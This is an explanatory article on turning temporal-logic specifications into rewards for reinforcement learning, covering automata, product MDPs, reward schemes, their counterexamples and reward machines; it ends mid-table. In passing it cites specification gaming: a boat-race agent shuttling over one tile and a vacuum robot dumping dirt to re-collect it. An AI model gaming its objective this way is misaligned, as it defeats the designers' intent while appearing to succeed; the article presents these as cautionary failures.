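# Temporal logic specifications and constrained reinforcement learning

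## What is a checkable specification for a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes the result and receives a number, the reward. Training changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers use the method where they cannot easily write the behaviour down by hand, for example to make a legged robot walk. The designer conveys the intended behaviour only through the reward, which often expresses it badly. A temporal-logic specification is another way to state what the agent should do, using a formula that is either true or false of any given run, so a person or a program can check the run against it. Two other approaches have much the same aim: reward machines, which are small automata that give rewards as events occur, and constrained Markov decision processes,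 which limit expected costs separately from the reward.

### Rewards and what they leave out

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the current state and action alone, however the agent got there. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and in general it assigns each action a probability in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

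return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps adds only about 0.35 to the return. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, and it could be computed if the transition probabilities were known. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) explains that a reinforcement learner lacks these probabilities and has to estimate them, explicitly or implicitly, from the runs it samples.

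Behind this set-up stands the "reward hypothesis", the idea that maximising an expected sum of rewards can capture anything we mean by a goal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examined it for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step and not on the history. They proved that some tasks have no such reward. In one of their examples there are two states with two actions each, and every policy is acceptable except the one that takes the second action in both states. Suppose a reward makes all three acceptable policies optimal. Then the second action must be as good as the first in each state taken separately, so taking it in both is optimal too, and the reward has let in the one policy the designer wanted to exclude. (If the acceptable policies only have to beat the bad one, and need not tie with each other, a suitable reward does exist.)

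A more everyday version of the problem arises when the order of events matters. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent on an office floor plan that has to visit the coffee machine and then an office. It starts on square (4,6), steps left to the machine, steps back right to (4,6), and walks down two squares to the office. The correct move from (4,6) is therefore left the first time and down the second. Reaching the office should earn a reward only if the agent visited the coffee machine first, but a reward function whose only input is the agent's position must give the same reward either way.

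Rewarding each stage separately can teach the agent the wrong behavior. In their lectures, *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*, Alechina and Logan use a test environment called the "boat race", in which a boat should sail round a course and earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. The agent learns to shuttle back and forth over a single tile instead. Adding a record of what has already happened to the state does work, but someone has to decide what to record.

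A reward that produces the right behaviour in one environment may fail in a slightly different one. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example. The agent should reach a goal without ever touching a bad state, such as a collision with a wall. One action takes the agent through a bad state for a single step and then always to the goal. The other traps the agent in a bad state forever with probability p, and otherwise takes it to the goal without touching one. The first action always fails the task, so the second is better for every p below 1.

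A designer could try to produce that preference with a reward of 1 at the goal, a penalty r for each step in a bad state, and a discount factor of 0.8. At p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 works, but at p = 0.3, no penalty does. One step in the bad state brings a discounted penalty of 0.8r, while being stuck there brings 0.8r + 0.64r + … = 4r, so the second action has an expected penalty of 4pr. Once p passes 0.2, this exceeds 0.8r, and a larger r only pushes the agent further towards the action that always fails. A designer who does not know p therefore cannot choose r with confidence, whereas the logical specification, "no bad state until the goal", is the same for every p.

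### Linear temporal logic

The language for such statements came from software verification. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, observed that most earlier work treated a correct program as one that halts with the right output. That definition doesn't fit an operating system, which is not supposed to halt. Pnueli argued that the properties people want to prove about programs are mainly invariance (something holds throughout the execution) and eventuality (whenever one situation arises, another follows later). Two operators from tense logic, G for "always" and F for "eventually", express both. For example, G(request implies F grant) means that every request to an operating system is eventually followed by a grant.

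Pnueli also showed that an algorithm can decide such questions when the system has finitely many states. To check that p always leads to q, one can delete every state in which q holds, then look for an infinite execution that starts from a p-state and stays within the remaining states. If there is none, the property holds. Pnueli mentions robot-control programs as one possible application, although all the paper's examples concern ordinary software.

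Later versions of linear temporal logic (LTL) added two operators, X for "next" and U for "until". A formula starts from atomic propositions, basic statements that are true or false in a state, and combines them by this grammar, in which *a* stands for any atomic proposition:

φ ::= a | not φ | φ and φ | φ or φ | X φ | F φ | G φ | φ U φ

The meaning is defined over an infinite run, step by step:

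- X φ is true at step i if φ is true at step i + 1.
- F φ is true at step i if φ is true at some step j ≥ i.
- G φ is true at step i if φ is true at every step j ≥ i.
- φ U ψ is true at step i if ψ is true at some step j ≥ i and φ is true at every step from i up to, but not including, j.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. The present counts as part of the future here, so F coffee is already true if there is coffee now. F φ is shorthand for "true U φ", and G φ is shorthand for "not F not φ".

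For the boat race, Alechina and Logan write G(up implies X((not up) U right)) and three more clauses of the same form. Under the first clause, once the boat has crossed the "up" arrow, it may not cross that arrow again before it reaches the "right" arrow. The other clauses apply the same rule to the remaining arrows on the course, so moving back and forth over one arrow violates the specification.

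A formula mentions propositions, but an environment has states, and the labelling function connects the two by returning the set of atomic propositions that are true in each state. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) describes it as a classifier, which fits because the truth of the formula depends on the run only through these labels. Some papers label transitions instead of states, which makes little difference. It matters more that a single proposition can combine several conditions. In a warehouse example from *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026), "has reached the object" means that the robot is within a distance r of the object, where somebody has to choose r, that the object has the right identification code, and that it weighs less than 10 units. Parac and colleagues add that real-world labelling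 functions are noisy because they rely on sensors or on other AI models.

### A courier robot

The running example from here on is a courier robot that must fetch coffee, then fetch the mail, and never enter a hazard zone. It adapts the office grid of Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, where an agent collects coffee and mail and should avoid stepping on the decorations, which break. With three atomic propositions, coffee, mail and hazard, the specification is

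F(coffee and F mail) and G not hazard.

The proposition coffee is true when the robot is at the coffee machine, mail when it is in the mail room, and hazard when it is in the hazard zone. In run 1, the robot reaches the coffee machine at step 1 and the mail room at step 3, then stands in an empty corridor forever. Run 2 is the same with coffee and mail swapped. To evaluate a formula by hand, we work from the inside out and fill in whether each part is true at every step.

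| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1: label** | none | coffee | none | mail | none |
| F mail | true | true | true | true | false |
| coffee and F mail | false | true | false | false | false |
| F(coffee and F mail) | true | true | false | false | false |
| **Run 2: label** | none | mail | none | coffee | none |
| F mail | true | true | false | false | false |
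| coffee and F mail | false | false | false | false | false |
| F(coffee and F mail) | false | false | false | false | false |

Only the column for step 0 determines whether a run satisfies the specification. Neither run enters the hazard zone, so G not hazard is true of both. Run 1 therefore satisfies the whole specification, and run 2 fails it because no mail comes after the coffee.

However, the formula is a little weaker than the English sentence, because it also permits "mail, coffee, mail", which is easy to miss. If the robot in run 2 went back to the mail room at step 5, the run would satisfy the formula, even though the robot had also been there before it had coffee. To rule out the early visit, a designer has to add the clause (not mail) U coffee.

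In a random environment, one policy can produce many different runs, and only some may satisfy the formula. The satisfaction probability is the probability that a run of the policy makes the formula true, and an agent with an LTL objective should maximise it. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe an agent with a choice between two actions. The first leads immediately to the target or to a dead end, each with probability 0.5. The second leads to a waiting state, from which the agent moves to the target with a small probability ε at each step. For the formula "eventually reach the target", the first action has satisfaction probability 0.5 and the second has 1. Unlike a discounted return, the second action's satisfaction probability does not fall as the average wait of 1/ε steps grows, because the "eventually" operator, F, sets no deadline.

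In general, the best policy for a formula also needs memory. At a junction between the coffee machine and the mail room, the correct turn depends on whether the courier has already been to the machine, and the courier cannot tell this from its position alone.

### What a finite observation can settle

LTL formulas describe infinite runs, but any test stops after finitely many steps. How much a test can show depends on the kind of formula. Yang and colleagues use an older classification of formulas to separate the cases that matter for learning.

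A *safety* formula asserts that something always holds, and any violation can be detected at a definite step. For example, G not hazard is violated as soon as the courier robot enters the hazard zone, and nothing it does later can undo the violation. A *guarantee* formula asserts that something eventually happens, and its satisfaction can be detected at a definite step. F coffee is satisfied as soon as the robot reaches the coffee machine, but an observer who has watched for an hour without seeing this cannot conclude that the formula is false. A *finitary* formula can always be determined true or false within some fixed number of steps H. "Coffee and X coffee", which requires the robot to be at the machine now and at the next step, needs only two steps. The finitary formulas are exactly those that are both safety and guarantee formulas.

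The courier's specification combines a guarantee formula with a safety formula, and the result belongs to neither class. No finite observation can confirm it, because the robot may still enter the hazard zone later. As long as the robot stays out of the zone, no finite observation can refute it either. Adding a time limit makes the specification finitary, as in "Fetch coffee and then mail within 500 steps, and stay out of the hazard zone for those 500 steps," but the designer has to choose the limit.

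Some requirements fall outside all three classes even when they are not combined with others. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must visit each of two offices infinitely often, stay out of the conference room when it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. The first requirement is G F office1 and G F office2, which means that at every point in the run, the robot will still visit each office again. The conference-room rule is G(busy implies not conference), and the brackets matter. Without them, the usual convention applies G to "busy" alone, and the formula means that if the room is busy for the whole run, the robot is not in it at step 0.

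Most training happens in episodes that end, which suggests interpreting the formulas over finite runs. This version of the logic is called LTLf. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) pointed out that the syntax stays the same but the meaning changes in ways that are easy to miss. F φ now means that φ holds at some step before the run is over, and G φ means that φ holds from now until the last step. If both of the courier's runs in the table stop at step 4, the verdicts are the same as before.

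Under LTLf, G F φ is true exactly when φ holds at the last step, because no step comes after it. The formula therefore no longer expresses repetition, and F G φ reduces to the same condition. A robot could satisfy the patrol requirement G F office1 by being in the office only at the last step. Conditional rules such as G(request implies F grant) keep a sensible meaning. The next operator also changes, since X φ is false at the last step whatever φ is. The boat-race formula would therefore count a run as a failure if the episode ended on an arrow tile, even if the boat had sailed perfectly. A "weak next" operator, which is true at the last step by definition, avoids this.

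### From verifying programs to training agents

Pnueli's logic was a tool for checking existing systems, and was only later used to tell a learner what to do. Littman and colleagues mention a precursor from 1996, in which Bacchus and co-authors used temporal logic to define rewards that depend on sequences of events. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) credits Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, with first proposing LTL as an objective for model-free reinforcement learning, which is learning without a model of the environment. Their algorithm looks for policies whose runs satisfy a given formula with probability one. It doesn't know the transition probabilities in advance but keeps a running estimate of them, so it is not strictly model-free. They tested it on a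 grid world and on a traffic network with intersections.

The change of use matters because verification theorems are conditional. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) describe them as showing that if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, then the behaviour satisfies certain requirements. For ordinary software, the assumptions describe a fixed, known machine. A robot works in surroundings that its designer knows only in part, and if it also learns, the proof has to cover behaviour that did not exist at design time. When the article first appeared in 2015, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark were doubtful about how far statistical guarantees for learning would go, since these mostly covered simple settings and needed prohibitively large samples even there.

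Russell and colleagues then separate verification from validity. Verification means checking whether the system meets its formal requirements ("Did I build the system right?"). Validity concerns whether a system that meets them is free of unwanted behaviour and consequences ("Did I build the right system?"). Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. A proof that it maximises the dirt it collects would be correct, but the requirement should have been about the cleanliness of the floor.

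A verified system can therefore still fail, either because its assumptions do not hold in the real world or because its requirement is wrong. Suppose someone has proved that the courier robot's policy satisfies the formula with probability 0.99. The proof assumes that the label "hazard" is true wherever there is a hazard, and that assumption fails if the sensors miss a spill. Even with perfect sensors, the formula does not require the robot to deliver anything. A robot that visits the coffee machine, visits the mail room and then parks in a corridor for good would satisfy it, as would one that takes a month to make the trip.

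Russell and colleagues point out that nobody can verify a specification in the way they can verify a system against it, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition to check the specification against. They add that, in software verification, people often find it harder to write a correct specification than to write correct code.

Every method for training an agent on a formula, a reward machine or a cost limit thus raises two separate questions. The first, which is mathematical and experimental, is what anyone can guarantee about the trained policy when experience is finite, the environment is unknown and a neural network may replace a table. The second is whether the formula, labels and thresholds describe the right thing.

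## How is a temporal-logic formula turned into a reward?

A formula is true or false of a whole infinite run, but a reinforcement learner needs a numerical reward after every step. The usual method is to translate the formula into an automaton, run the automaton alongside the environment, work out which long-run behaviour makes the formula true, and reward the agent for that behaviour. Verification researchers had settled everything except the reward before anyone trained an agent on a formula. Designing the reward turned out to be the hard part, and an influential early scheme was incorrect.

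### From formula to automaton

An automaton has a finite set of memory states and a rule that picks the next memory state from the current one and the current label. The courier's formula, F(coffee and F mail) and G not hazard, needs four memory states if no square carries two labels at once:

| Memory state | After "coffee" | After "mail" | After "hazard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | has coffee | start | failed |
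| has coffee | has coffee | done | failed |
| done | done | done | failed |
| failed | failed | failed | failed |

An empty label leaves the memory state unchanged. If the robot visits the coffee machine and then the mail room, the automaton moves from "start" through "has coffee" to "done" and stays there. If the robot visits them in the opposite order and then stops, the automaton reaches "has coffee" and stays there.

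An infinite run has no last state to check, so a Büchi automaton defines acceptance by transitions. It marks some of its transitions as accepting, and it accepts any run that takes accepting transitions infinitely often. For the courier, the accepting transitions are those from "done" to "done".

The courier's automaton is also deterministic, meaning each label leads to exactly one next state. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every LTL formula. A standard example is F G dock, "eventually stay in the dock forever", because the labels seen so far never determine whether the robot has entered the dock for the last time. A deterministic Rabin automaton avoids this limitation by also specifying transitions that may occur only finitely often. Its acceptance condition is a list of pairs (B, G), and it accepts a run if, for at least one pair, transitions in G occur infinitely often and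 transitions in B only finitely often. F G dock needs only one pair, with the steps inside the dock in G and the steps outside it in B. Other formulas need several pairs, which later caused problems.

### The product and its end components

Next, the automaton and the environment run side by side, forming a product MDP. Each of its states is a pair (s, q), where s is the environment's state and q is the automaton's. Under action *a*, the product moves from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the environment's probability of moving from s to s′, if the automaton moves from q to q′ on the current label. Otherwise, the probability is zero.

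A learner can simulate the product without knowing any of these probabilities. It takes a step in the environment, looks up the label and updates the memory state. The junction between the coffee machine and the mail room is now several states, one for each memory state, so a policy that depends only on the current product state can turn left in one and right in another.

This enlarges the state space, because the numbers of states multiply. In Sadigh and colleagues' traffic experiment, the road network had 320 states and the automaton had 37, so the product had 11,840 states for just two intersections.

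Whether a run in the product succeeds depends on where it settles. An end component is a set of product states, with some of the actions available in each, in which the agent can stay forever and can get from any state to any other. With probability 1, a run settles in an end component. For a Büchi automaton, an end component is accepting if it contains an accepting transition, since the agent can stay inside and take that transition infinitely often. The highest achievable satisfaction probability is therefore the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component. For the courier robot, this means reaching "done" somewhere from which it can avoid the hazard zone forever.

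If the transition probabilities are known, a program can find the accepting end components with graph algorithms and then compute the best way to reach them. Without those probabilities, a reinforcement learner needs a reward that leads it to the accepting components.

### Why paying for accepting transitions fails

The obvious reward is 1 for every accepting transition. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, compared two policies that show what is wrong with it. Suppose a robot must keep returning to an office, G F office. Policy A walks a loop that passes through the office at every tenth step without fail. Policy B goes through a faulty door, which lets the robot into the office for good with probability 0.5 and otherwise shuts it out for good. A satisfies the formula with probability 1 and B with probability 0.5. With a discount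 factor γ of 0.99, however, the expected returns are

A: γ⁹ + γ¹⁹ + γ²⁹ + … = γ⁹/(1 − γ¹⁰) ≈ 9.6

B: 0.5 × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 0.5/(1 − γ) = 50.

The learner picks B. Raising the discount factor toward 1 does not help, because the comparison then approaches one of average reward per step, which is 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B. The return depends on how often the robot is in the office, but only whether the visits ever stop matters for satisfying the formula.

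Sadigh and colleagues used a more careful version of this reward in 2014. For one Rabin pair (B, G), their agent receives a positive reward in the good states G, a negative reward in the bad states B and zero elsewhere. They run the learner once for each pair, then check the resulting policies for any that satisfy the formula with probability 1. They state as a theorem that if such a policy exists, this procedure will find one for at least one pair, given a discount factor close enough to 1 and a large enough penalty.

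They tried it on a 5 × 5 grid where the agent had to visit regions A and B infinitely often and never enter region C. Each action was a diagonal direction. Choosing "upper right", for example, moved the agent right or up with probability 0.4 each and left it in place with probability 0.2. With rewards of +500 and −500 and a discount factor of 0.98, the agent learned a suitable policy after 600 trials of 200 steps.

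Hahn and colleagues showed with two small counterexamples that the theorem is false. In one, the agent starts in a corner of a 2 × 2 grid. The two neighbouring cells are labelled g₀ and g₁, and the opposite corner is forbidden. The formula is (F G g₀ or F G g₁) and G not forbidden, so the agent must settle in either neighbouring cell. The action "rest" keeps the agent where it is, and "go" moves it to the other cell in its row with probability p and otherwise to the other cell in its column.

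Under the right policy, the agent goes once and then rests wherever it lands, which satisfies the formula with probability 1. But the Rabin automaton has one pair for g₀ and another for g₁, and each training run uses the reward from a single pair. An agent trained on the g₀ pair that lands in the g₁ cell gets no reward for resting there, so it goes again and risks entering the forbidden corner. At p = 0.5, the best policy for either pair satisfies the formula with probability 2/3.

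The mistake in the original proof is a proposition, which Sadigh and colleagues state without proof, that a policy can satisfy the formula with probability 1 only if a single pair covers every component in which its runs may settle. The 2 × 2 grid is a counterexample, because some runs of the successful policy settle under one pair and some under the other.

The other counterexample has only one pair, and its set B is empty, so there is no penalty for a designer to increase. One action satisfies the formula with certainty, and another is a gamble whose outcome depends on a probability p. Once p exceeds 1/2, the policy with the highest average reward takes the gamble. This is the same problem as with policies A and B.

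*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) addresses the difficulty with several pairs by adding the pair's index to the state, so nobody has to choose a pair before training. The number of states grows only in proportion to the number of pairs.

### Letting the agent make the guess

Hahn and colleagues instead chose a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has an initial part and a final part. The final part is deterministic and contains all the accepting transitions, and a run that enters it cannot leave. The only free choice is when to jump to the final part and which state to jump to.

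*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the formula F G a or F G b. The automaton waits in its initial state until it jumps to one of two other states. It can stay in one only while *a* holds, and in the other only while *b* holds. In the product MDP, these jumps become extra actions for the agent, which change the memory state but not the environment. Choosing one amounts to declaring, for example, that *a* will always hold from now on. If the declaration is false, the agent cannot take it back during that episode, but it can choose differently in the next one.

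In the 2 × 2 grid, the agent can go once, see where it has landed, and then make the matching declaration. An ordinary nondeterministic automaton would not work, because its choices can depend on what happens later in the run, which no agent can know. Suitable limit-deterministic automata avoid this problem and can still represent every LTL formula.

Success now always means taking infinitely many accepting transitions. Hahn and colleagues turn this condition into a reward by adding a sink, an extra state that the agent can never leave. Whenever the product takes an accepting transition, it goes to the sink with a small probability 1 − ζ and continues as usual with probability ζ. The agent receives a reward only for reaching the sink, and without discounting, the value of a policy is its probability of ever getting there.

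After n accepting transitions, the probability of not having reached the sink is ζⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. Policy A makes infinitely many accepting transitions, so it reaches the sink with probability 1, however far apart those transitions are. Policy B reaches it with probability 0.5. Both values equal the policies' probabilities of satisfying the formula, so the scheme ranks the two correctly.

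The probability of reaching the sink can exceed the probability of satisfying the formula, because a run may enter the sink after a few accepting transitions and be rewarded for a task it would later have failed. Hahn and colleagues bound this error by (1 − ζ)f, where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles in an end component. If δ is the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policies and the next best, it is enough to choose ζ so that (1 − ζ)f is below δ for every policy. Neither f nor δ is known in advance. But if some policy can satisfy the formula with probability 1, every ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory.

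In practice ζ matters even then. One of their test environments offers two chains of states. The first has accepting transitions throughout but ends in a component without any, while the second has none until it reaches an accepting component at the end. The second chain is the right choice, but for small ζ, Q-learning (a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state) assigned the two equal values. With ζ = 0.5, a run with twenty accepting transitions misses the sink only about once in a million times, so the first chain almost never fails during learning. The satisfaction probability of the learned policy jumped from 0.5 to 1 once ζ was high enough, but the estimated value of the first chain reached its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

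A model checker, given a complete description of each environment, confirmed the satisfaction probabilities that the learner had found for 21 test models. The models included the grid and the traffic network of Sadigh and colleagues, and the largest had 122 states.

### Discounting only where it does no harm

Bozkurt and colleagues pointed out that Q-learning without discounting may settle on wrong values in the sink scheme. Suppose that every estimate starts at 1 and that the agent can go around a loop forever without reaching the sink. Each state on the loop is then updated from the next state's estimate, which is also 1, so the estimates never fall to the true value of 0.

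Ordinary discounting would fix this, but it would also bring back the original problem. If accepting transitions lead to the sink with probability 0.01 and every step has a discount factor of 0.99, policy A is worth about 0.09 and policy B about 0.25. B again has the higher value because it reaches the sink sooner.

The solution of Bozkurt and colleagues is to use two discount factors. An accepting state pays a reward of 1 − γ_B and multiplies everything after it by γ_B. All other states pay nothing and multiply everything after them by γ, which is much closer to 1. To see why this works, imagine that γ is exactly 1. A run that visits accepting states infinitely often then has the return

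(1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1,

however long it takes between visits. A run with only b such visits has the return 1 − γ_B^b, which is close to 0 if γ_B is close to 1.

The real γ has to be below 1 for the learning algorithm to converge. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore let both factors approach 1 together, with γ approaching so much faster that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) goes to 0. They proved that the value of every policy, from every state, then converges to its probability of visiting accepting states infinitely often. It follows that, in any given finite environment, there is a threshold for γ above which a policy with the highest return also has the highest satisfaction probability. For policies A and B, and with the factors that they used in their experiments, γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the values come out almost right:

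| Payment scheme | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction probability | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 per accepting transition, discount 0.99 | 9.6 | 50 |
| 1 per accepting transition, average per step | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Sink with probability 0.01, no discounting | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sink with probability 0.01, discount 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Two discount factors | 0.99 | 0.5 |

The scheme was tested on small grids where the robot moved as intended with probability 0.8 and slipped sideways otherwise. In one task, it had to reach either of two kinds of safe cell and stay there without touching an unsafe cell. The shortest route touched an unsafe cell with probability 0.2. After 100,000 episodes, the robot had learned a longer route that succeeds with probability 1.

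The other task placed the robot in a nursery, where it had to go back and forth between a baby and its charger, avoid a danger zone, and fetch an adult only if it had woken the baby. The formula has six clauses. An automatic translator turned it into an automaton with 47 states, which led to a product with 940 states. Writing the six clauses takes some care, as writing a correct reward by hand would have.

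Even a correct reward can be hard to learn from if it comes too rarely. If the courier must visit office 1 and office 2 infinitely often and never enter the hazard zone, a standard Büchi automaton imposes an order on the offices and accepts only when the courier has completed a round. Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, keep a separate set of accepting transitions for each office and add a short memory vector that records the offices visited since the last complete round. The courier then gets a reward the first time it visits each office in a round, in either order.

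One approach gives a fixed reward for each accepting transition and discounts every step in the usual way. It counts a policy as satisfying a formula if the probability of satisfaction is above zero, which is a much weaker requirement than maximising that probability. Policy B, which satisfies its formula with probability 0.5, would therefore qualify.

### No discounted reward works for every environment

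Each scheme that ranks A above B has a parameter, ζ or γ, that must be close enough to 1, and how close depends on transition probabilities that the learner does not know. For example, suppose the courier can finish its errand by a short route, which takes 10 steps but leads into the hazard zone with probability 0.1, or by a safe detour of 60 steps. It earns 1 for every step in the memory state "done". With γ = 0.99, the short route is worth 81 and the detour 55, so the learner takes the short route. It prefers the detour only if γ is above roughly 0.998. If the detour took 600 steps, γ would have to be above 0.9998.

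*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that there is no optimality-preserving translation from reachability ("eventually reach the target") to discounted rewards. Such a translation would compute the reward from the states, actions, labels and formula alone, and every policy that is optimal for the reward would also be optimal for the formula, whatever the transition probabilities are. The result holds even for rewards that depend on the entire history, and the same is true for safety formulas.

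Their proof uses an environment with four states, and the order of the steps matters:

1. Fix any reward and any discount factor. The agent chooses once, between action 1 and action 2.
2. Suppose first that action 1 leads straight to the target and that action 2 leads to a waiting state that the agent never leaves. The reward must then favour action 1 by some margin.
3. Now change the probabilities slightly. The agent leaves the waiting state for the target with a tiny probability at each step, so action 2 reaches the target with probability 1, though usually after a very long wait. Action 1 now fails with a small probability.
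4. Action 2 has become the only optimal choice for the formula. But early steps dominate a discounted return, and the early steps have hardly changed, so the reward still favours action 1.

The result is consistent with the theorem of Bozkurt and colleagues because each environment has a discount factor that works, even though no single value works for all of them. In practice, designers pick a value such as 0.99999 and hope that it is high enough. Alur and colleagues also considered translations that may change the environment, as the product construction does, provided that the learner can still simulate the changed environment without knowing the probabilities. Even then, no translation of reachability or safety into discounted rewards guarantees that nearly optimal policies for the reward are nearly optimal for the formula.

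### Average reward, with and without memory

If discounting causes the trouble, a natural alternative is to maximise the average reward per step over an infinite run. Alur and colleagues showed that this works for reachability with one bit of memory. The agent earns 0 until it reaches the target and 1 at every step afterwards, so its expected average reward equals its probability of reaching the target. For safety, the agent earns 1 until it violates the safety condition and 0 at every step afterwards.

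Repetition is harder to express as a reward. Alur and colleagues proved that no finite-state reward that depends only on labels works for G F b, "b infinitely often", in all environments. The average reward must be higher for a run with b at every step than for a run in which b never occurs. But a run in which b occurs only once in every million steps also satisfies the formula, and its average reward may be almost as low as if b never occurred. If the agent has to choose between this run and an option that gives b at every step with a very small risk of failure, the risky option has the higher expected reward, as it did with policies A and B. Alur and colleagues left open whether a reward that also depends on the states and actions would do better.

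To answer this question, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) first showed in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that the reward must depend on earlier steps as well as the current one. Suppose a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current step, a car that makes its one visit and then stays at home forever has the same average reward as a car that never leaves home, because one trip does not affect an average over infinitely many steps. This is true even if the designer knows every transition probability.

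Le and colleagues proved that every LTL formula has an optimality-preserving translation if the reward can use finite memory, in the form of a reward machine. Giving a reward of 1 for each step inside an accepting end component does not work, because such a component can contain loops that are not accepting. Suppose the task is to visit room 2 infinitely often, and the robot can either rest in room 1 or walk back and forth between the rooms. Both rooms belong to the accepting component, so the robot would receive the full reward for resting in room 1 forever. Le and colleagues therefore pick a smaller component and prescribe exactly one action in each of its states, so that following these actions makes the run accepting. The agent receives a reward of 1 per step as long as it follows them, and 0 once it deviates.

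To find these components, the designer needs to know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. If the possible transitions are also unknown, the reward machine records every transition seen so far, computes the components from that record, and updates them whenever a new transition appears. This construction is correct, but the machine is enormous because it needs a memory state for every set of transitions the agent might have seen. With 100 possible transitions, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ such sets. If the possible transitions are known from the start, the reward machine is only about as large as the automaton for the formula.

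Le and colleagues also gave an algorithm for learning with such a reward. It solves a series of discounted problems, using a discount factor of 1 − 1/k in round k and requiring greater accuracy each round. With probability 1, every round after some point returns an optimal policy. However, the algorithm cannot detect when it has reached that point, and no algorithm can bound the number of samples in advance for LTL formulas in general.

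Restricting the formulas and the environments is more practical. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, require that the agent be able to get from any state to any other. They also require that a run that satisfies the formula still satisfy it after any finite stretch of behaviour is added to the front. G F office and F(coffee and F mail) both meet this second requirement. The courier's full specification does not, because one step into the hazard zone violates it permanently.

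Under these restrictions, a reward of 1 per accepting transition is safe to use. Policy B had a high average reward because it collected so much in the half of its runs where it got through the door. If no door can lock permanently, a robot that fails to get in can try again, and the policy with the highest average reward satisfies the formula with probability 1.

The automaton itself may also contain a transition that cannot be undone. An agent that has declared "from now on, *a* will always hold" cannot withdraw the declaration, even if the environment would let it start again. Kazemi and colleagues add an action that resets the automaton to its initial state but incurs a penalty. The penalty has to be large enough that no good policy keeps resetting forever, and how large again depends on the unknown environment. For a suitable penalty, they proved that an existing average-reward version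 of Q-learning converges to an optimal policy from a single run, without returning the robot to its starting point. In their experiments it did so reliably, including in cases where earlier methods failed.

They also let the designer add an ordinary reward and maximise it among the policies that satisfy the formula. In their example, the formula is G F a, but the agent earns its reward in the other state, where *a* is false. If it spends k steps there between visits to *a*, its average reward is k/(k + 2), which approaches 1 as k grows. An agent with unlimited memory can keep lengthening the gaps forever and reach an average of 1. A designer who writes G F office and adds a reward for something else should expect very rare visits to the office.

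In the newest work, *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) drop the reward altogether. They object that the method of Le and colleagues came without an implementation and doesn't indicate when good policies appear. The product construction reduces every LTL formula to a reachability problem, so their algorithm learns to reach the target directly. The number of samples it needs could be calculated from the smallest non-zero transition probability in the environment, but that probability is unknown. The algorithm therefore tries 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, also halving its error tolerance each round.

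At some round the guess falls below the true value. Later, the tolerance falls below the gap between the best policies and the next best, so any nearly optimal policy must then be exactly optimal. With probability 1, only optimal policies appear from some round on, and on standard benchmarks optimal policies appeared quickly. That round depends on the same smallest probability and gap between policies, so the designer still can't calculate it beforehand.

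## What do reward machines add?

The schemes so far translate a formula into an automaton and attach a reward to the accepting transitions. With a reward machine, the designer can draw the automaton directly and put a reward of any size on each transition. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) proposed this in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. They observed that a learner has to discover the environment's transition probabilities by experience, but somebody programmed the reward function, so there is little reason to hide it from the learner. A learner with access to the reward function can use its structure, such as the division of a task into two stages, to learn faster.

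### The courier's reward machine

A simple reward machine has four parts:

- a finite set of machine states, one of which is the initial state;
- a set of terminal states, which end the episode;
- a transition function, which gives the next machine state from the current one and the current label;
- a reward function, which gives a number for each machine state and label.

For the courier robot, each cell below gives the next machine state and the reward. The states "done" and "failed" are terminal.

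| Machine state | coffee | mail | hazard | no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
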